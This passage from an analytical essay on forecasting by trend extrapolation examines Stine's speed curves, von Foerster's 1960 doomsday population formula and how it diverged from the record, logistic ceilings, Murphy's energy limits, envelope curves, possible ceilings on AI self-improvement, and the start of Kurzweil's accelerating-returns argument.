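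If the officers did make this forecast, how much credit they deserve depends on whether they plotted only aircraft or included rockets. Kelly puts the aircraft speed record at the end of 1953 at 1,215 kilometres an hour, or about 755 mph. Reaching 17,500 mph took more than four doublings in four years, which hardly anyone would have predicted from aircraft alone. But a small two-stage rocket had already reached about 5,150 mph over New Mexico in 1949. Rockets needed fewer than two more doublings to reach 17,500 mph, and both superpowers were soon funding the long-range missiles that would achieve this.

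Most other forecasters expected spaceflight to come later than it did. According to the introduction to Stine's essay, a planetarium director predicted shortly after Sputnik that there would be a crewed rocket in space by 1968 and a crewed trip to the Moon in about 2000. Stine guessed that a person would reach orbit in 1967. But by January 1960, *Look* magazine had printed a timetable, based on the views of well-informed sources, that correctly put people in orbit by the end of 1961 and on the Moon between 1967 and 1969.

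### Speed after 1961

Yuri Gagarin orbited the Earth in April 1961, as Stine expected. In May 1969 the crew of Apollo 10 reached 24,791 mph on the way back from the Moon, and nobody travelled faster for more than half a century. Any crew returning from the Moon meets the atmosphere at close to that speed, so another lunar flight can change the record only slightly. Astronauts on the Space Shuttle flew at about 17,500 mph in 1982, the year for which the extrapolated trend gave a near-infinite speed. Gagarin had flown at about the same speed as the Shuttle.

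The failure was visible long before 1982. A hyperbola that passes through Gagarin's speed and reaches infinity in 1982 gives 28,000 mph for 1969, close to the Apollo figure, but 52,500 mph for 1975 and 184,000 mph for 1980. Stine's points rose more steeply than this hyperbola before 1961, so any curve that followed them closely would have missed sooner. By the early 1970s the United States had stopped flying to the Moon, and nobody was building a faster crewed vehicle.

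Uncrewed spacecraft seem to do better, at least when speed is measured relative to the Sun. NASA's Parker Solar Probe reached about 430,000 mph in December 2024, compared with 157,000 mph for the German-American probe Helios 2 in 1976. That is still a doubling time of about 33 years. Both probes gained most of their speed by falling towards the Sun, and Earth itself moves at 67,000 mph on this measure. For speed at departure from Earth, the record rose from about 25,000 mph for Luna 1 in 1959 to about 36,000 mph for New Horizons in 2006, little more than half a doubling in 47 years.

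The Technium's *Plateau of Progress* describes a graph of top speed on a logarithmic scale by George Whitesides, then head of the space tourism company Virgin Galactic. The line had been flat for decades. Whitesides pointed out that if the old tenfold increases resumed, people could reach the speed of light by 2060, and Kelly bet against it. This exponential extrapolation reaches the speed of light almost 80 years after Stine's curve reaches unlimited speed.

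### Stine's other curves

Stine claimed that all trend curves were rising rapidly and that all of them would become vertical before 2000. The forecasts he attached to them have not done well:

- Life expectancy: anyone born after 2000 would live forever, barring accidents. American life expectancy was about 70 years in 1960 and 79 in 2024, a gain of about seven weeks a year. People born since 2000 still die of disease. Sullivan (1996), in *PREDICTION*, a review of Stine's essay for a mailing list, thought this forecast might yet turn out largely accurate if nanotechnology succeeded quickly.
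- Energy: by 1981 one person would control as much energy as the whole Sun produces. In 1981 all of humanity together used about 10 trillion watts, and the Sun's output is nearly 40 trillion times that. Stine also expected commercial fusion power within years, and no fusion plant sells electricity yet.
- Computing: by 1970 engineers might build a computer with as many circuits as the brain, which he put at four billion. A single machine held that many memory cells by 1985, when the Cray-2 supercomputer came out, so on his own figure he was about 15 years early. But the brain has about 86 billion neurons, each with thousands of connections, and matching a count of parts didn't make the Cray-2 think.
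- Population: early in the 21st century there would not be enough room on Earth for everybody.

He also listed the knowledge that young people must absorb and the shortening of historical cycles, but it is hard to say what an infinite value of either would mean. His best forecast was about computing, and Sullivan credited him with foreseeing the exponential growth of computer power.

Stine warned against extending one curve while holding everything else fixed. The advice was good, but he used it to treat the rising curves as evidence for one another. He dismissed starvation, birth control and mass destruction as ways out of the population problem because they seemed incompatible with the other rising trends, although birth control turned out to be a large part of the solution.

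### A formula for world population

Heinz von Foerster, Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot made a much more careful argument about population in *Doomsday*, a 1960 paper in *Science*. Von Foerster worked at the University of Illinois and was a leading figure in cybernetics, the study of systems that regulate themselves. Mora and Amiot were his students.

They began with the standard equation dN/dt = aN, where N is the population and a is births minus deaths per person per year. If a is constant, growth is exponential. Biologists usually assume that a falls as N rises, because crowded animals compete for food and attract predators. This gives a logistic curve, which fits the growth of fruit fly populations in milk bottles reasonably well.

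Von Foerster and colleagues suggested that people are different because they can communicate. They form coalitions, and a larger coalition may be better at overcoming the hazards of nature, so a could rise with N. The paper tentatively assumes that a = a₀N^(1/k), where a₀ and k are positive constants to be found from the data. Putting this into the standard equation gives

dN/dt = a₀N^(1 + 1/k)

This is the growth law with a returns exponent of 1 + 1/k, which is above 1 for any positive k, so the population must become infinite at a finite date. To find the date, consider the quantity N^(−1/k). The equation makes it fall at a constant rate of a₀/k, so it reaches zero at some date t₀, and when it is zero N is infinite. Rearranging gives

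N = K/(t₀ − t)^k

where K is a constant equal to (k/a₀)^k.

The researchers collected 24 estimates of world population from the time of Christ to 1958, leaving out any that seemed to copy each other, and found the three constants that fitted best. The blow-up date was 2026.87, plus or minus 5.5 years, and k was 0.990, plus or minus 0.009. With K at 1.79 × 10¹¹, the formula is

N = 1.79 × 10¹¹/(2026.87 − t)^0.99

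The formula's typical error on the historical estimates was about 7 per cent. Because k is so close to 1, the growth rate is nearly proportional to the population and is roughly one divided by the number of years left until the formula reaches infinity. The doubling time is about half the years left. In 1960 the formula gave growth of 1.5 per cent a year and a doubling time of 34 years.

The decimal .87 falls in mid-November. The margin of five and a half years on each side made the exact day meaningless, but 13 November was a Friday and von Foerster's birthday.

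### How far back the pattern went

In an early kind of hindcast, von Foerster and colleagues calculated that Charlemagne, with the population evidence he could have had, could have predicted doomsday to within 300 years, Elizabeth I to within 110, and Napoleon to within 30. If this is right, the predicted blow-up date was stable for more than a thousand years, which would be impressive support for the formula.

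Later estimates of past populations weaken the claim. For the time of Christ the formula gives about 95 million people, while modern estimates are roughly two to three times as high. Modern estimates for 1700, 1800 and 1900 are about 0.6, 1 and 1.65 billion. A plain hyperbola through the first two figures becomes infinite in about 1950, and one through the last two in about 2054. Napoleon would have been in or near the right century, but off by about 77 years rather than 30.

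Yakovenko (2025), in *Imminent Peak of World Population and CO2 Emissions*, refitted the pattern to data from 10,000 BC to 2023. He found that population at first grew exponentially, taking more than a thousand years to double. Growth then gradually accelerated and became hyperbolic only around 1700. Extrapolating the hyperbolic period gives a blow-up date of 2030, close to the original. The economist Javier Birchenall was more critical of early forecasts in an October 2026 essay for *Science*. He argued that someone in 200 BC who extended the Neolithic trend would have expected today's population by the year 1000, according to Nautilus' *In 1960, Mathematicians Predicted that Earth’s Population Would Reach Infinity* (2026).

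The formula describes perhaps 250 years of history quite well, but it fits two millennia much less closely than its authors believed. For fun, they also extended it further back, where it gives a population of one about 200 billion years ago, before the universe existed.

### The forecast against the record

The table compares the formula with United Nations estimates, in billions. It also shows an exponential curve that starts from the actual population in 1960 and grows at 1.9 per cent a year, the average rate of the 1950s according to current UN figures. The last two columns give average yearly growth since the year in the row above.

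| Year | Formula | Exponential | UN estimate | Growth, formula | Growth, actual |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 2.8 | 3.0 | 3.0 | – | – |
| 1970 | 3.3 | 3.6 | 3.7 | 1.6% | 2.0% |
| 1980 | 4.0 | 4.4 | 4.4 | 1.9% | 1.9% |
| 1990 | 5.0 | 5.3 | 5.3 | 2.4% | 1.8% |
| 2000 | 6.9 | 6.4 | 6.2 | 3.1% | 1.5% |
| 2010 | 10.9 | 7.8 | 7.0 | 4.6% | 1.3% |
| 2020 | 26.6 | 9.4 | 7.9 | 8.9% | 1.2% |
| 2025 | 96 | 10.4 | 8.2 | 26% | 0.9% |

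For 40 years the formula was never wrong by more than about 12 per cent. In the 1960s and 1970s its figures were, unexpectedly, too low. Birchenall writes that hyperbolic growth "consistently outperformed conventional demographic projections", which kept underestimating growth in those decades. A 1951 UN projection, for example, put the population of 1980 at between 3.0 and 3.6 billion, while the formula gives 4.0 billion and the true figure was 4.4 billion.

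"Consistently" seems too strong, though. In 1958 the UN projected 6.3 billion people for 2000, which was nearly right and better than the formula's 6.9 billion. The plain exponential is also more accurate than the formula in every row after 1960. The formula's good record up to 1990 is therefore evidence that population would keep growing fast for a few decades, which many simple curves would have predicted. It is little evidence for the hyperbola in particular, which is the only one of these curves that gives a doomsday.

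The formula's predictions become absurd near the end, with the population passing 200 billion at the start of 2026 and reaching one person per square metre of land about 11 hours before the blow-up. The webpage *End of the world in 2026?* lets readers vary the constants, and suggests that a blow-up date of around 2100 with k at 1.17 also fits reasonably well. A modest change in one exponent can therefore move the predicted date by more than 70 years.

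### Why births stopped following resources

Unlike Stine, von Foerster and colleagues had a mechanism, in which more people produce better technology and better technology supports more people. Kremer's 1993 growth model has the same mechanism and leads to nearly the same formula.

Let A be the level of technology. In Kremer's simplest version, A improves at a percentage rate of gN, where g is a constant. Land is fixed, so output is A·N^α with α below 1, and each additional person adds less than the one before. Output per person is A/N^(1−α). Population grows until output per person is just enough to live on, so N^(1−α) must rise in proportion to A. The percentage growth of N is then the percentage growth of A divided by 1 − α, which gives

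dN/dt = gN²/(1 − α)

This is von Foerster's equation with k = 1. Kremer also looked for evidence that larger populations produce more technology. Rising seas separated the Old World, the Americas, Australia and Tasmania at the end of the last ice age. By about 1500, when Europeans began to reconnect them, their levels of technology ranked roughly in order of their size. The comparison is suggestive, but it covers only four regions, which also differed in climate, crops and animals.

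The assumption that better technology leads to more people stopped holding. For most of history, a society that produced more food soon had more people. Then death rates fell, followed some decades later by birth rates, first in parts of Europe and later almost everywhere. Demographers call this the demographic transition. Population grows faster than ever between the two declines, and the world as a whole was at that stage when von Foerster and colleagues wrote. Annual global population growth peaked at about 2.3 per cent in 1963, according to IBTimes UK's *End of the World Prediction*, and has since fallen below 1 per cent.

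In the early 1960s women had about five children each on average, and now they have a little more than two. World output per person roughly tripled over the same period, so the fall in births was not caused by the kind of shortage that limits a population of fruit flies in a bottle. *V pátek skončí svět, spočítali v 60. letech vědci v Science* (2026), a ČT24 article for the Czech public broadcaster, lists the causes that researchers mention most often: family planning, women's education, access to contraception, the cost of raising children in cities and the fall in child deaths. These changes tend to happen together, so it is hard to say how much each contributed. But several of them come with greater wealth, so extra resources now tend to go with fewer births, the opposite of what the formula requires.

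Kremer, who had thirty more years of data, included this slowdown in the fuller version of his model. Once technology improves faster than population can grow, incomes rise above subsistence, and at high enough incomes people have fewer children. Population growth then peaks and declines while technology continues to improve. Some writers think growth could accelerate again. Scott Alexander, whose retelling of the doomsday equation the SSC Podcast (2019) recorded, has suggested that AI could restore the broken feedback between population and technology by doing research in place of the missing people.

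Biology would have stopped population from following the hyperbola soon afterwards even if families had stayed large. The formula requires growth above 4 per cent a year from 2002, which is about the highest rate of natural increase (births minus deaths) any whole country has ever had. From 1987 it also requires the population to double in less than 20 years, though people need roughly that long to grow up and have children. According to Ord's analysis, a real blow-up requires the generation time of the feedback loop to shrink towards zero, which is impossible for human generations.

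### A joke, a warning and a conditional forecast

Von Foerster and colleagues forecast an infinite population only if growth continued as it had over the previous two thousand years, a condition they state in their subtitle. The political scientist Roger Pielke (2026), in *Doomsday Friday*, takes this condition seriously and credits them with showing that the trend could not last another century. The trend has since changed.

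The text has fewer qualifications than the subtitle. It expresses "considerable confidence" that technology will keep up with population for at least three more generations, and concludes that our great-great-grandchildren will not starve but "will be squeezed to death". To prevent this, it proposes a "peoplo-stat", a mechanism to hold population steady by cutting the birth rate to about half, or just over two children per family. The paper notes that others had suggested legislation and heavy taxes on larger families. It also mentions space travel, but says the travellers could not be permitted to re-enter.

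The historian Alan MacEachern, in *Dr. Doom and the Housewife*, went through von Foerster's papers to find out how serious he was. Von Foerster had trained as a magician, and he never admitted in print that the article was a performance. An early draft had humanity "choke" to death. When *Science* sent him a reply it planned to publish, he wrote a withering rebuttal. He learned at the last moment that the reply was itself a joke and had to revise his rebuttal. MacEachern finds it unclear whether the peoplo-stat meant voluntary birth control or compulsion. Luis Rocha, who discussed the paper with von Foerster, says in *Prediction misses the point of von Foerster's "doomsday" equation* (2026) that the aim was to show that a static model was hopeless and that people should act on population before finite resources limited it.

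Many readers missed or ignored the humour. SciTechDaily's *Scientists Predicted Humanity Would End on November 13, 2026* (2026) recounts that mathematicians and demographers wrote to *Science* to call the work "ridiculous" and "manifestly absurd", and that the authors vigorously defended their mathematics. Textbooks on genetics, ecology and demography kept citing the equation into the 1980s, usually at face value, and a witness from the chemical industry quoted it to a Canadian parliamentary committee in 1963. The condition in the subtitle is a fairly good defence for the authors, but not for people who repeated the date without it.

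The birth rate did halve, as the paper proposed, mostly without a peoplo-stat. Pielke attributes the change to families choosing to have fewer children. He also points out that the coercive programmes some governments adopted, such as forced sterilisation in India and the one-child policy in China, caused enormous suffering.

### When the day came

The predicted doomsday, Friday 13 November 2026, passed with about 8.3 billion people alive. Pielke congratulated his readers on surviving. In *News just in*, the mathematician Sarah Hart (2026) writes that the BBC asked her on 12 November what she thought about the end of the world. Researchers marked the date with a "Doomsday Conference" in a Vienna palace (Hindustan Times, *Doomsday predictions have value, even if they're wrong*, 2026).

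Birchenall's essay contains the most serious criticism. According to Nautilus's summary, the mathematics was sound, but von Foerster mistook the demographic conditions of his own time for permanent ones. This is Popper's complaint about trends and laws, applied to a formula that looked like a law. Birchenall illustrated the point with his own calculation that if the world's population shrank as fast as Japan's, by 0.77 per cent a year, nobody would be left on Tuesday 5 May 3108. A constant decline at that rate would actually leave about two million people alive on that date, so the precision of his forecast is no more justified than that of von Foerster's. According to *Un flop la stima del 1960 sulla crescita record della popolazione*, a report in the Italian newspaper Alto Adige, he also recommends the same caution about AI, because present progress can be real and significant without having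 to keep accelerating.

### When the departures first showed

Over the short term, Stine's curve was right about a crewed orbit in 1961, and the Air Force forecast, if genuine, was right about 1957. A hyperbola drawn from Stine's figures roughly matched actual top speeds until 1969. Then top speed stopped rising, and anyone who kept plotting the points could see within a few years that the curve no longer fit.

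The population formula stayed close to the truth for much longer, and its failure was harder to see. The actual growth rate peaked in 1963, while the formula required it to rise every year. By the middle of the 1970s the actual rate had fallen below the required one, but the total population was so far ahead of the formula that it did not fall behind until around 1993. In 1987 the systems scientist Stuart Umpleby published "World Population: Still Ahead of Schedule" in *Science*. The title was correct, but the population grew by about 1.8 per cent that year, and the formula required 2.5. Someone who checked only the total would have thought the forecast was succeeding for 30 years after the growth rate peaked.

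## S-curves, finite limits and what they rule out

Top speed and world population both fell away from their curves, as a common objection to extrapolation would lead anyone to expect. People usually put the objection in a sentence: every exponential turns out to be the start of an S-curve. As an argument, it runs:

1. Every physical quantity has an upper limit, because the part of the universe that people can reach is finite.
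2. A quantity that grows towards an upper limit must eventually stop growing.
3. Therefore the trend will level off.

The premises are hard to dispute, though "level off" is slightly too specific, since a quantity can also peak and fall, as a mine's output does. The argument rules out a literal infinity without any data. Nothing travels faster than light, so in 1961 Stine's readers could already have rejected unlimited speed, without waiting until 1982.

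The argument that growth must eventually reach a ceiling holds whether that ceiling is twice the present level or a trillion times higher, and whether growth slows next year or in a thousand years. A critic who uses it against a forecast of tenfold growth therefore has to show that the ceiling is less than ten times the present level.

### Energy use followed to its physical end

Tom Murphy, a physicist at the University of California, San Diego, calculated when growing energy use would reach some physical limits. In *Galactic-Scale Energy* (2011), a post on his blog Do the Math, he started with US energy use, which had grown by about 2.9 per cent a year since 1650. He lowered the rate to 2.3 per cent, because at that rate energy use rises tenfold every century, and applied it to the 12 terawatts (trillion watts) that he took as the world's energy use. The table follows his steps, which Resilience's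 *Galactic-scale energy* (2011) reprints in full.

| Years from 2011 | Energy use compared with 2011 | What would have to supply it |
|---|---|---|
| 275 | 600 times | Solar panels of 20% efficiency on all land |
| 345 | 2,800 times | Perfect solar panels on all land |
| 400 | 10,000 times | Perfect solar panels on all land and sea |
| 1,350 | 30 trillion times | The whole output of the Sun |
| 2,450 | 3 trillion trillion times | All 100 billion stars in the Milky Way |

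In *Limits to economic growth* (2022), Murphy himself rules out the last step, because light needs at least 100,000 years to cross the galaxy and the table allows only 1,100. If settlers spread outwards at a fixed top speed, the volume of space they can reach grows with the cube of time. After t years, that volume's yearly growth rate is 3/t, which is 3 per cent after 100 years but only 0.3 per cent after 1,000. So moving into space cannot sustain exponential growth forever, however low the rate.

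The dates depend little on the starting level of energy use or the size of the ceiling. Murphy's 2022 version starts from 18 terawatts, which makes each date only 18 years earlier. Ord puts the number of stars in the galaxy at 200 billion, and with twice as many, growth would reach the limit 30 years later. The growth rate matters more. At 1 per cent a year, energy use would match the output of the Sun after about 3,100 years.

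Switching to another source of energy doesn't help much. Nearly all the energy people use ends up as heat, and the Earth can lose heat only by radiating it into space. Murphy estimates the surface temperature, in kelvin, as

T = ((S + w)/4σ)^(1/4) + 33

Here S is the sunlight the Earth absorbs, about 960 watts per square metre of the disc it presents to the Sun, w is the waste heat from human energy use, measured the same way, and σ is the Stefan–Boltzmann constant, which relates temperature to radiated power. The 33 accounts for the greenhouse effect. In 2000, w was about 0.11 watts. If it rises tenfold every century, it adds 0.7 degrees by 2200, 7 degrees by 2300 and more than 50 by 2400, and the surface reaches the boiling point of water about 30 years later. This limit applies to fusion plants too. Solar panels on the ground largely avoid it, since they use energy that the Earth absorbs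 anyway, but energy demand would exceed the available sunlight at about the same time.

Murphy thinks energy use will more likely peak within decades, before it reaches the physical ceiling, as population growth slows and fossil fuels run down. He notes that growth in energy use has already weakened over the last 50 years. The ceiling gives only the latest possible date for growth to end, so it is a very good reason to reject a forecast of 2.3 per cent growth for 2,000 years but almost no help in planning power stations for 2060.

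Even a critical post on the economics blog Noahpinion accepted that exponential growth cannot go on forever. Murphy's further claim, that economic output must level off too, is more open to dispute, because output isn't a physical quantity and energy use per dollar of output has fallen by about 1 per cent a year. But suppose physical resources stop growing when they make up half of the economy, while total output keeps rising tenfold a century. Their share falls to 5 per cent after 100 years and 0.5 per cent after 200, so food and fuel become almost free. Murphy finds this absurd, because everyone needs them and one rich person could buy the whole supply.

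This argument about prices is less secure than the one about heat. In *Revisiting the physical limits to economic growth*, Abbot and Malani (2025) combined simple physical and economic models. Depending on which plausible assumptions they used, waste heat either stopped growth within a few hundred years or never did. They think slow growth could continue for a thousand years or more, partly because people can substitute plentiful resources for scarce ones.

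### Why early data hide the ceiling

If physics gives only a distant limit, a forecaster might hope to find the real ceiling by looking for signs of slowing in the data. The logistic curve shows why this is difficult. As A climbs towards a ceiling K, the ratio A/(K − A) grows exponentially all the way up. While A is small, K − A is almost equal to K, so A itself looks exponential. The exponential that matches this early part is K × A/(K − A), which is larger than A by a factor of

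1/(1 − A/K)

The exponential is 1 per cent too high at one hundredth of the ceiling, 11 per cent too high at a tenth, and 100 per cent too high at half. Between a tenth and a half, A/(K − A) rises from 1/9 to 1, which takes 3.2 of the original doubling times, or just over six years for something that initially doubles every two years. An 11 per cent error is easy to miss in measurements of technology, so the forecaster may have little warning.

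The growth rate gives an earlier signal than the level, as it did for world population, but it is also noisier. Suppose a technology improves by 30 per cent a year when it is far below its ceiling, and by 27 per cent a year when it reaches a tenth of that ceiling. If random shocks move the yearly figure by about 15 percentage points, as they did for the price of solar modules, even a forecaster who knew the original rate exactly would need about a hundred yearly readings at the lower rate to be reasonably sure that it had fallen. But the technology would go from a tenth of its ceiling to half of it in a little over seven years.

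Hyperbolic growth can end with even less warning. Ord suggests modelling its end with a subtracted term, as in the logistic equation. One simple version is dA/dt = A² − A³/K, where K is the ceiling. The percentage growth rate is then A(1 − A/K), which keeps rising until A is halfway to the ceiling. With a ceiling of 100, A takes 0.92 units of time to go from 1 to 10 and only another 0.10 to reach 50. A rising growth rate is therefore not evidence that the ceiling is far away.

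Murphy ran into the same difficulty with real data when a reader pointed out that American energy use had fallen below his exponential. In *Does the Logistic Shoe Fit?* (2011) he tried logistic curves instead. One levelled off at 4.4 terawatts, compared with actual use of about 3 at the time. Another, which assumed a finite stock of fuel, peaked in 2009 at just above 3.1 terawatts and then declined. Both fitted recent decades much better than the exponential, but Murphy reports that they were hard to tell apart using the data. Growth had slowed, but the data did not show whether energy use would rise by almost half or go into a long decline. In 2024 it was still a little above 3 terawatts, so neither had clearly happened.

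Debecker and Modis (1994), in *Determination of the Uncertainties in S-Curve Logistic Fits*, measured this uncertainty with some 35,000 fits to simulated data. Their rule of thumb is that if the data cover at least half of the curve, and each point is accurate to better than 10 per cent, the estimated ceiling will be within 20 per cent of the true one, with 90 per cent confidence. Modis (2007), in *Strengths and weaknesses of S-curves*, gives the figures for the same study as 40,000 fits and 95 per cent confidence.

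An error of 20 per cent would be good enough for most purposes, but it is demanding to require data that reach halfway to the ceiling. Growth per year peaks at that point, so predicting a slowdown by then adds little. A forecaster also needs some idea of the ceiling to tell whether the data reach halfway. And the rule applies only if the process is logistic.

Modis, who has also used the logistic curve to argue against Kurzweil, warns that fitted ceilings tend to be too low. He says that every fitting program makes the curve flatten as early as the data allow, and that noise makes this worse. To compensate, he makes several fits with different weights on the data and keeps the highest ceiling that seems reasonable. Even so, one of his forecasts of the number of American Nobel laureates was 18 per cent too low ten years later. He replied to critics that this was within the expected error,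 which is fair, but an error range that wide limits how useful the method is.

Modis's example of Microsoft has held up less well. In 2007 he thought the company might have filled about half of its niche, and he favoured a curve on which its revenue would rise and then fall, like the sales of a single product. By 2025 its yearly revenue had more than tripled after adjusting for inflation. He had made an exception for a change so great that Microsoft became, in effect, a different species, and its move into cloud computing may qualify. If so, his curve could have been roughly right for the old business even though his forecast for the company was badly wrong.

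### Envelope curves

Forecasters' standard answer to the S-curve objection is to extend the envelope curve of the best available performance, as Stine did for travel speed, instead of the curve of a single technology. Suppose each new technology has a ceiling ten times higher than the one before, and a new one takes over every 20 years. Each follows an S-curve, but the envelope rises tenfold every 20 years. We would then learn very little about the envelope by showing that today's technology is close to its ceiling.

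The envelope of successive S-curves is still subject to limits. Modis describes long chains of S-curves, each beginning as the last one ends, and calculates that the transition is smoothest if the new process is about 3 per cent complete when the old one is about 90 per cent complete. He also points out that such a chain can form one large S-curve. A forecaster who has seen three or four technologies replace each other may have seen only the lower half of that larger curve.

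Robert Ayres, a physicist who turned to economics, defended envelope forecasting in the late 1960s. Ayres (2006), in *Turning point*, repeats what he calls the strongest argument for expecting growth to continue. The economy has a lot of inertia, so it is more likely to continue past trends than to depart from them. This argument puts the burden of proof on whoever predicts a break, and the hindcasts broadly support it over a horizon of a few years.

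In the same article, Ayres took on that burden. He had publicly opposed *The Limits to Growth*, the 1972 report that predicted trouble from finite resources in most of its scenarios, but he no longer believed that exponential growth could be taken for granted until 2100. He listed seven past drivers of growth in rich countries. Four had largely run their course: the division of labour, the expansion of trade, the movement of unpaid household and farm work into the paid economy, and saving. Two more, borrowing against future income and using up natural resources, could not continue indefinitely.

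That left the efficiency with which machines turn fuel into useful work. Engineers had made the largest gains before 1970, especially in power stations, and progress had slowed since. A model by Ayres and his colleague Benjamin Warr, in which useful work drives the economy, reproduced American growth from 1900 to 1998. Ayres concluded that US growth was almost certainly slowing and "could soon cease altogether".

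American economic growth did slow, from about 3.5 per cent a year in the second half of the 20th century to an average of about 2 per cent since 2006. Ayres had also warned that debt was inflating the economy like a bubble, and a severe recession began at the end of 2007. But growth resumed, and by 2024 the economy was about 40 per cent larger than when he wrote. The model closely fitted 98 years of data, but its forecast for the next 18 was too low.

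Ayres used inertia to argue both for and against continued growth. Extending the trend in output gives more growth, but he also appealed to inertia to predict that efficiency would continue to improve more and more slowly, which in his model ends growth. Forecasters therefore can't rely on inertia alone; they also need a theory of growth to determine which trend drives the others.

### Whether a successor always arrives

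Defenders of envelope curves often go further and claim that a new technology will always turn up when an old one is exhausted. Travel across the Atlantic is a fair test of this claim. Sailing ships took about two months to cross, and a forecaster might have expected that to continue until steamships arrived. According to Do the Math's *Ruthless Extrapolation*, crossings became faster by about 1.2 per cent a year in the age of the steamship, a trend that would have led to a 37-hour crossing by 2012. No ship is that fast, but by then aeroplanes had made the speed of ships irrelevant.

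Transatlantic flight times improved by 5.7 per cent a year until Concorde crossed in little more than three hours. The same trend would have given a 19-minute crossing by 2012 and one faster than light by about 2200. Concorde stopped flying in 2003, and passengers went back to slower planes. It cost too much to run, and nobody has yet built a successor that enough people would pay for, although no law of physics prevents a faster crossing than Concorde's.

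Lighting has a better record. Murphy's graph covers five successive replacements, from candles to gas lamps, incandescent bulbs, halogen lamps, fluorescent tubes and finally LEDs, and the best light output per watt has risen roughly tenfold per century. But lumens measure light by how strongly the human eye responds to it, so a watt of white light can contain only a limited number of lumens. LEDs are within a factor of about three of that limit. At the historical rate, lighting will reach it around 2070, and no invention can then produce more lumens per watt of white light.

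Even without a limit like this, five replacements are much weaker evidence than the length of the curve suggests. A graph may have hundreds of data points, but only the replacements are evidence that another successor will arrive. A rule from the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace gives a rough estimate of the chance. If n attempts have all succeeded, and we know nothing else about the chance of success, the chance that the next m will all succeed is (n + 1)/(n + m + 1). After five replacements, this gives 86 per cent for a sixth, 38 per cent for ten more in a row and 6 per cent for a hundred more, and the chance approaches zero as m increases.

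Real inventions aren't identical trials, and an engineer who knows of a promising successor in a laboratory should be more confident than this. But people draw envelope curves for fields where successors arrived, and that selection is a reason to be less confident. The record supports betting on the next replacement in a field with plenty of room for improvement, but not the claim that a replacement will always arrive.

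### How well anyone can locate a ceiling

Limits from physical law are the easiest to locate. We know the speed of light exactly, and the maximum efficiency of a lamp or an electric motor almost as well. These limits matter only when a technology is close to them. Electric motors are 80 to 90 per cent efficient, so their efficiency can rise by at most a quarter. Computing has much more room to improve. Erasing one bit of information at room temperature releases at least about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules of heat, but today's chips use many thousands of times more, and circuits that erase nothing could in principle avoid the limit.

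Limits on energy and materials are harder to estimate. Sunlight is easy to measure, but the amount of a mineral that people can extract depends on prices and methods. In 1900, prospectors in Alaska found copper ore that was up to 70 per cent metal. Miners had exhausted it by 1938, and typical copper ore today contains less than 1 per cent. Murphy takes this as a sign that people have already used the best resources, which is true of the ore. Yet the world now mines more than ten times as much copper as it did when the Alaskan mines peaked. A forecaster who counted only rich ore would have set the limit on copper production far too low.

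The limit on a particular kind of hardware or algorithm changes whenever someone changes the design. Engineers, for example, have printed chip features far smaller than they once thought possible. The limit set by training data, the examples from which an AI system learns, is even harder to estimate, because people can count the available words but can't easily tell how much a better method could learn from them.

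Ord lists six possible ceilings for AI systems that improve AI:

- Intelligence per unit of resources: even the best possible hardware and algorithms have to run on the matter and energy within reach, and the solar system has only one star. The energy is known fairly precisely, but nobody knows how much intelligence it could support.
- The hardware paradigm: the best possible silicon chip may fall far short of what physics allows.
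- The algorithmic paradigm: the best possible neural network may fall far short of what another design could do with the same computing power.
- Training data: the data people have or could collect lack much of what a system would need in some fields, especially knowledge that depends on context or that people cannot put into words.
- Intelligence itself: a perfect reasoner would still have to do experiments, would still lose games that were stacked against it, and could not predict every chaotic system.
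- Earlier limits: progress may stall because of some shortcoming in the AI that starts the process.

The last of these could lie anywhere, even just above present systems. Ord complains that people sometimes assume an intelligence explosion would stop only at the limits of intelligence, and then treat the result as all-knowing or perfectly rational. It could stop much lower, and different explosions might stop at different levels. Growth could also change shape before it stopped. Ord thinks a minimum generation time might well impose a maximum growth rate, which would turn super-exponential growth into ordinary exponential growth.

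Many economic models of AI progress include no ceiling. In the growth law dA/dt = kA^r, a value of r below 1 means diminishing returns, but A still grows without limit. Ord points out that this unlimited growth comes from the choice of a power law. The models can help show how fast AI might improve under given returns, but they aren't evidence that it could improve without limit, because they assume there is no limit.

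The same uncertainty counts against critics who are sure that AI will level off soon. To rule out AI far beyond human ability, a critic would have to show that a ceiling lies near the human level. Chess programs passed the world champion in 1997 and have kept improving since, so the ceiling in chess was not near the human level. But every game of chess ends with a clear result, which makes progress easy to measure and reward. Ord suspects that AI may level off in fields where nobody has a reliable way to score the answers.

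## The argument from the long record of accelerating change

Ray Kurzweil agrees that every single technology levels off. He argues that technology as a whole will keep accelerating anyway, for long enough to produce a singularity. This is his law of accelerating returns, and in *The Singularity Is Near* the argument runs roughly as follows:

1. The pace of change has accelerated throughout the record, through one technology after another.
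2. The acceleration is general. It runs through biological evolution, human history and technology, and today it is clearest in information technology.
3. It will continue at least until the middle of this century.
4. Cheap computers will therefore match the brain's processing power, and software based on studies of the brain will bring human-level AI by 2029.
5. Machine intelligence will keep growing after that, and by 2045 it will have transformed human life.

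Kurzweil expected the machine intelligence created in 2045 alone to be a billion times as powerful as all human intelligence in 2005, which is still a finite amount. In his 2003 exchange with Vinge and Moravec, he had already preferred double-exponential growth, which never reaches infinity. His date of 2045 is therefore the year in which the curve passes a level he considered high enough, and a different level would give a different year.

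### Twenty-eight milestones

Early in the book Kurzweil presents a chart of great events, from the formation of the Milky Way to the internet. It shows how long ago each event happened and how much time passed before the next one, both on logarithmic scales. The points fall close to a straight line, and the gaps shrink from billions of years to a few decades.

The data came from Theodore Modis, who became one of Kurzweil's sharpest critics. *Why the Singularity Cannot Happen* (Modis, 2012) describes how he gathered 15 timelines of turning points in the history of the universe, with 302 events in all. He sorted the events into time intervals that get shorter towards the year 2000, looked for clusters, and used the clusters to date 28 "canonical milestones", including the origin of life, the domestication of fire, the Renaissance and, last, the internet in 1995.

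Modis acknowledges the weaknesses of this collection. Only one timeline, Carl Sagan's Cosmic Calendar, covered the whole period with dates. The Nobel laureate Paul Boyer supplied another complete list without dates, so Modis added them. One list consisted of Modis's own guesses, and one came from an assignment that a biology professor had posted online for his class. Most of the others covered only the period their authors specialised in.

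Modis (2006), in *The Singularity Myth*, criticized Kurzweil for using these lists without checking them. Worse, Kurzweil had added an average of 13 of the lists as another list, then claimed 15 independent sources. The complaint is fair, because an average adds no new information. But it doesn't weaken the chart much, since the line would look the same without the extra list.

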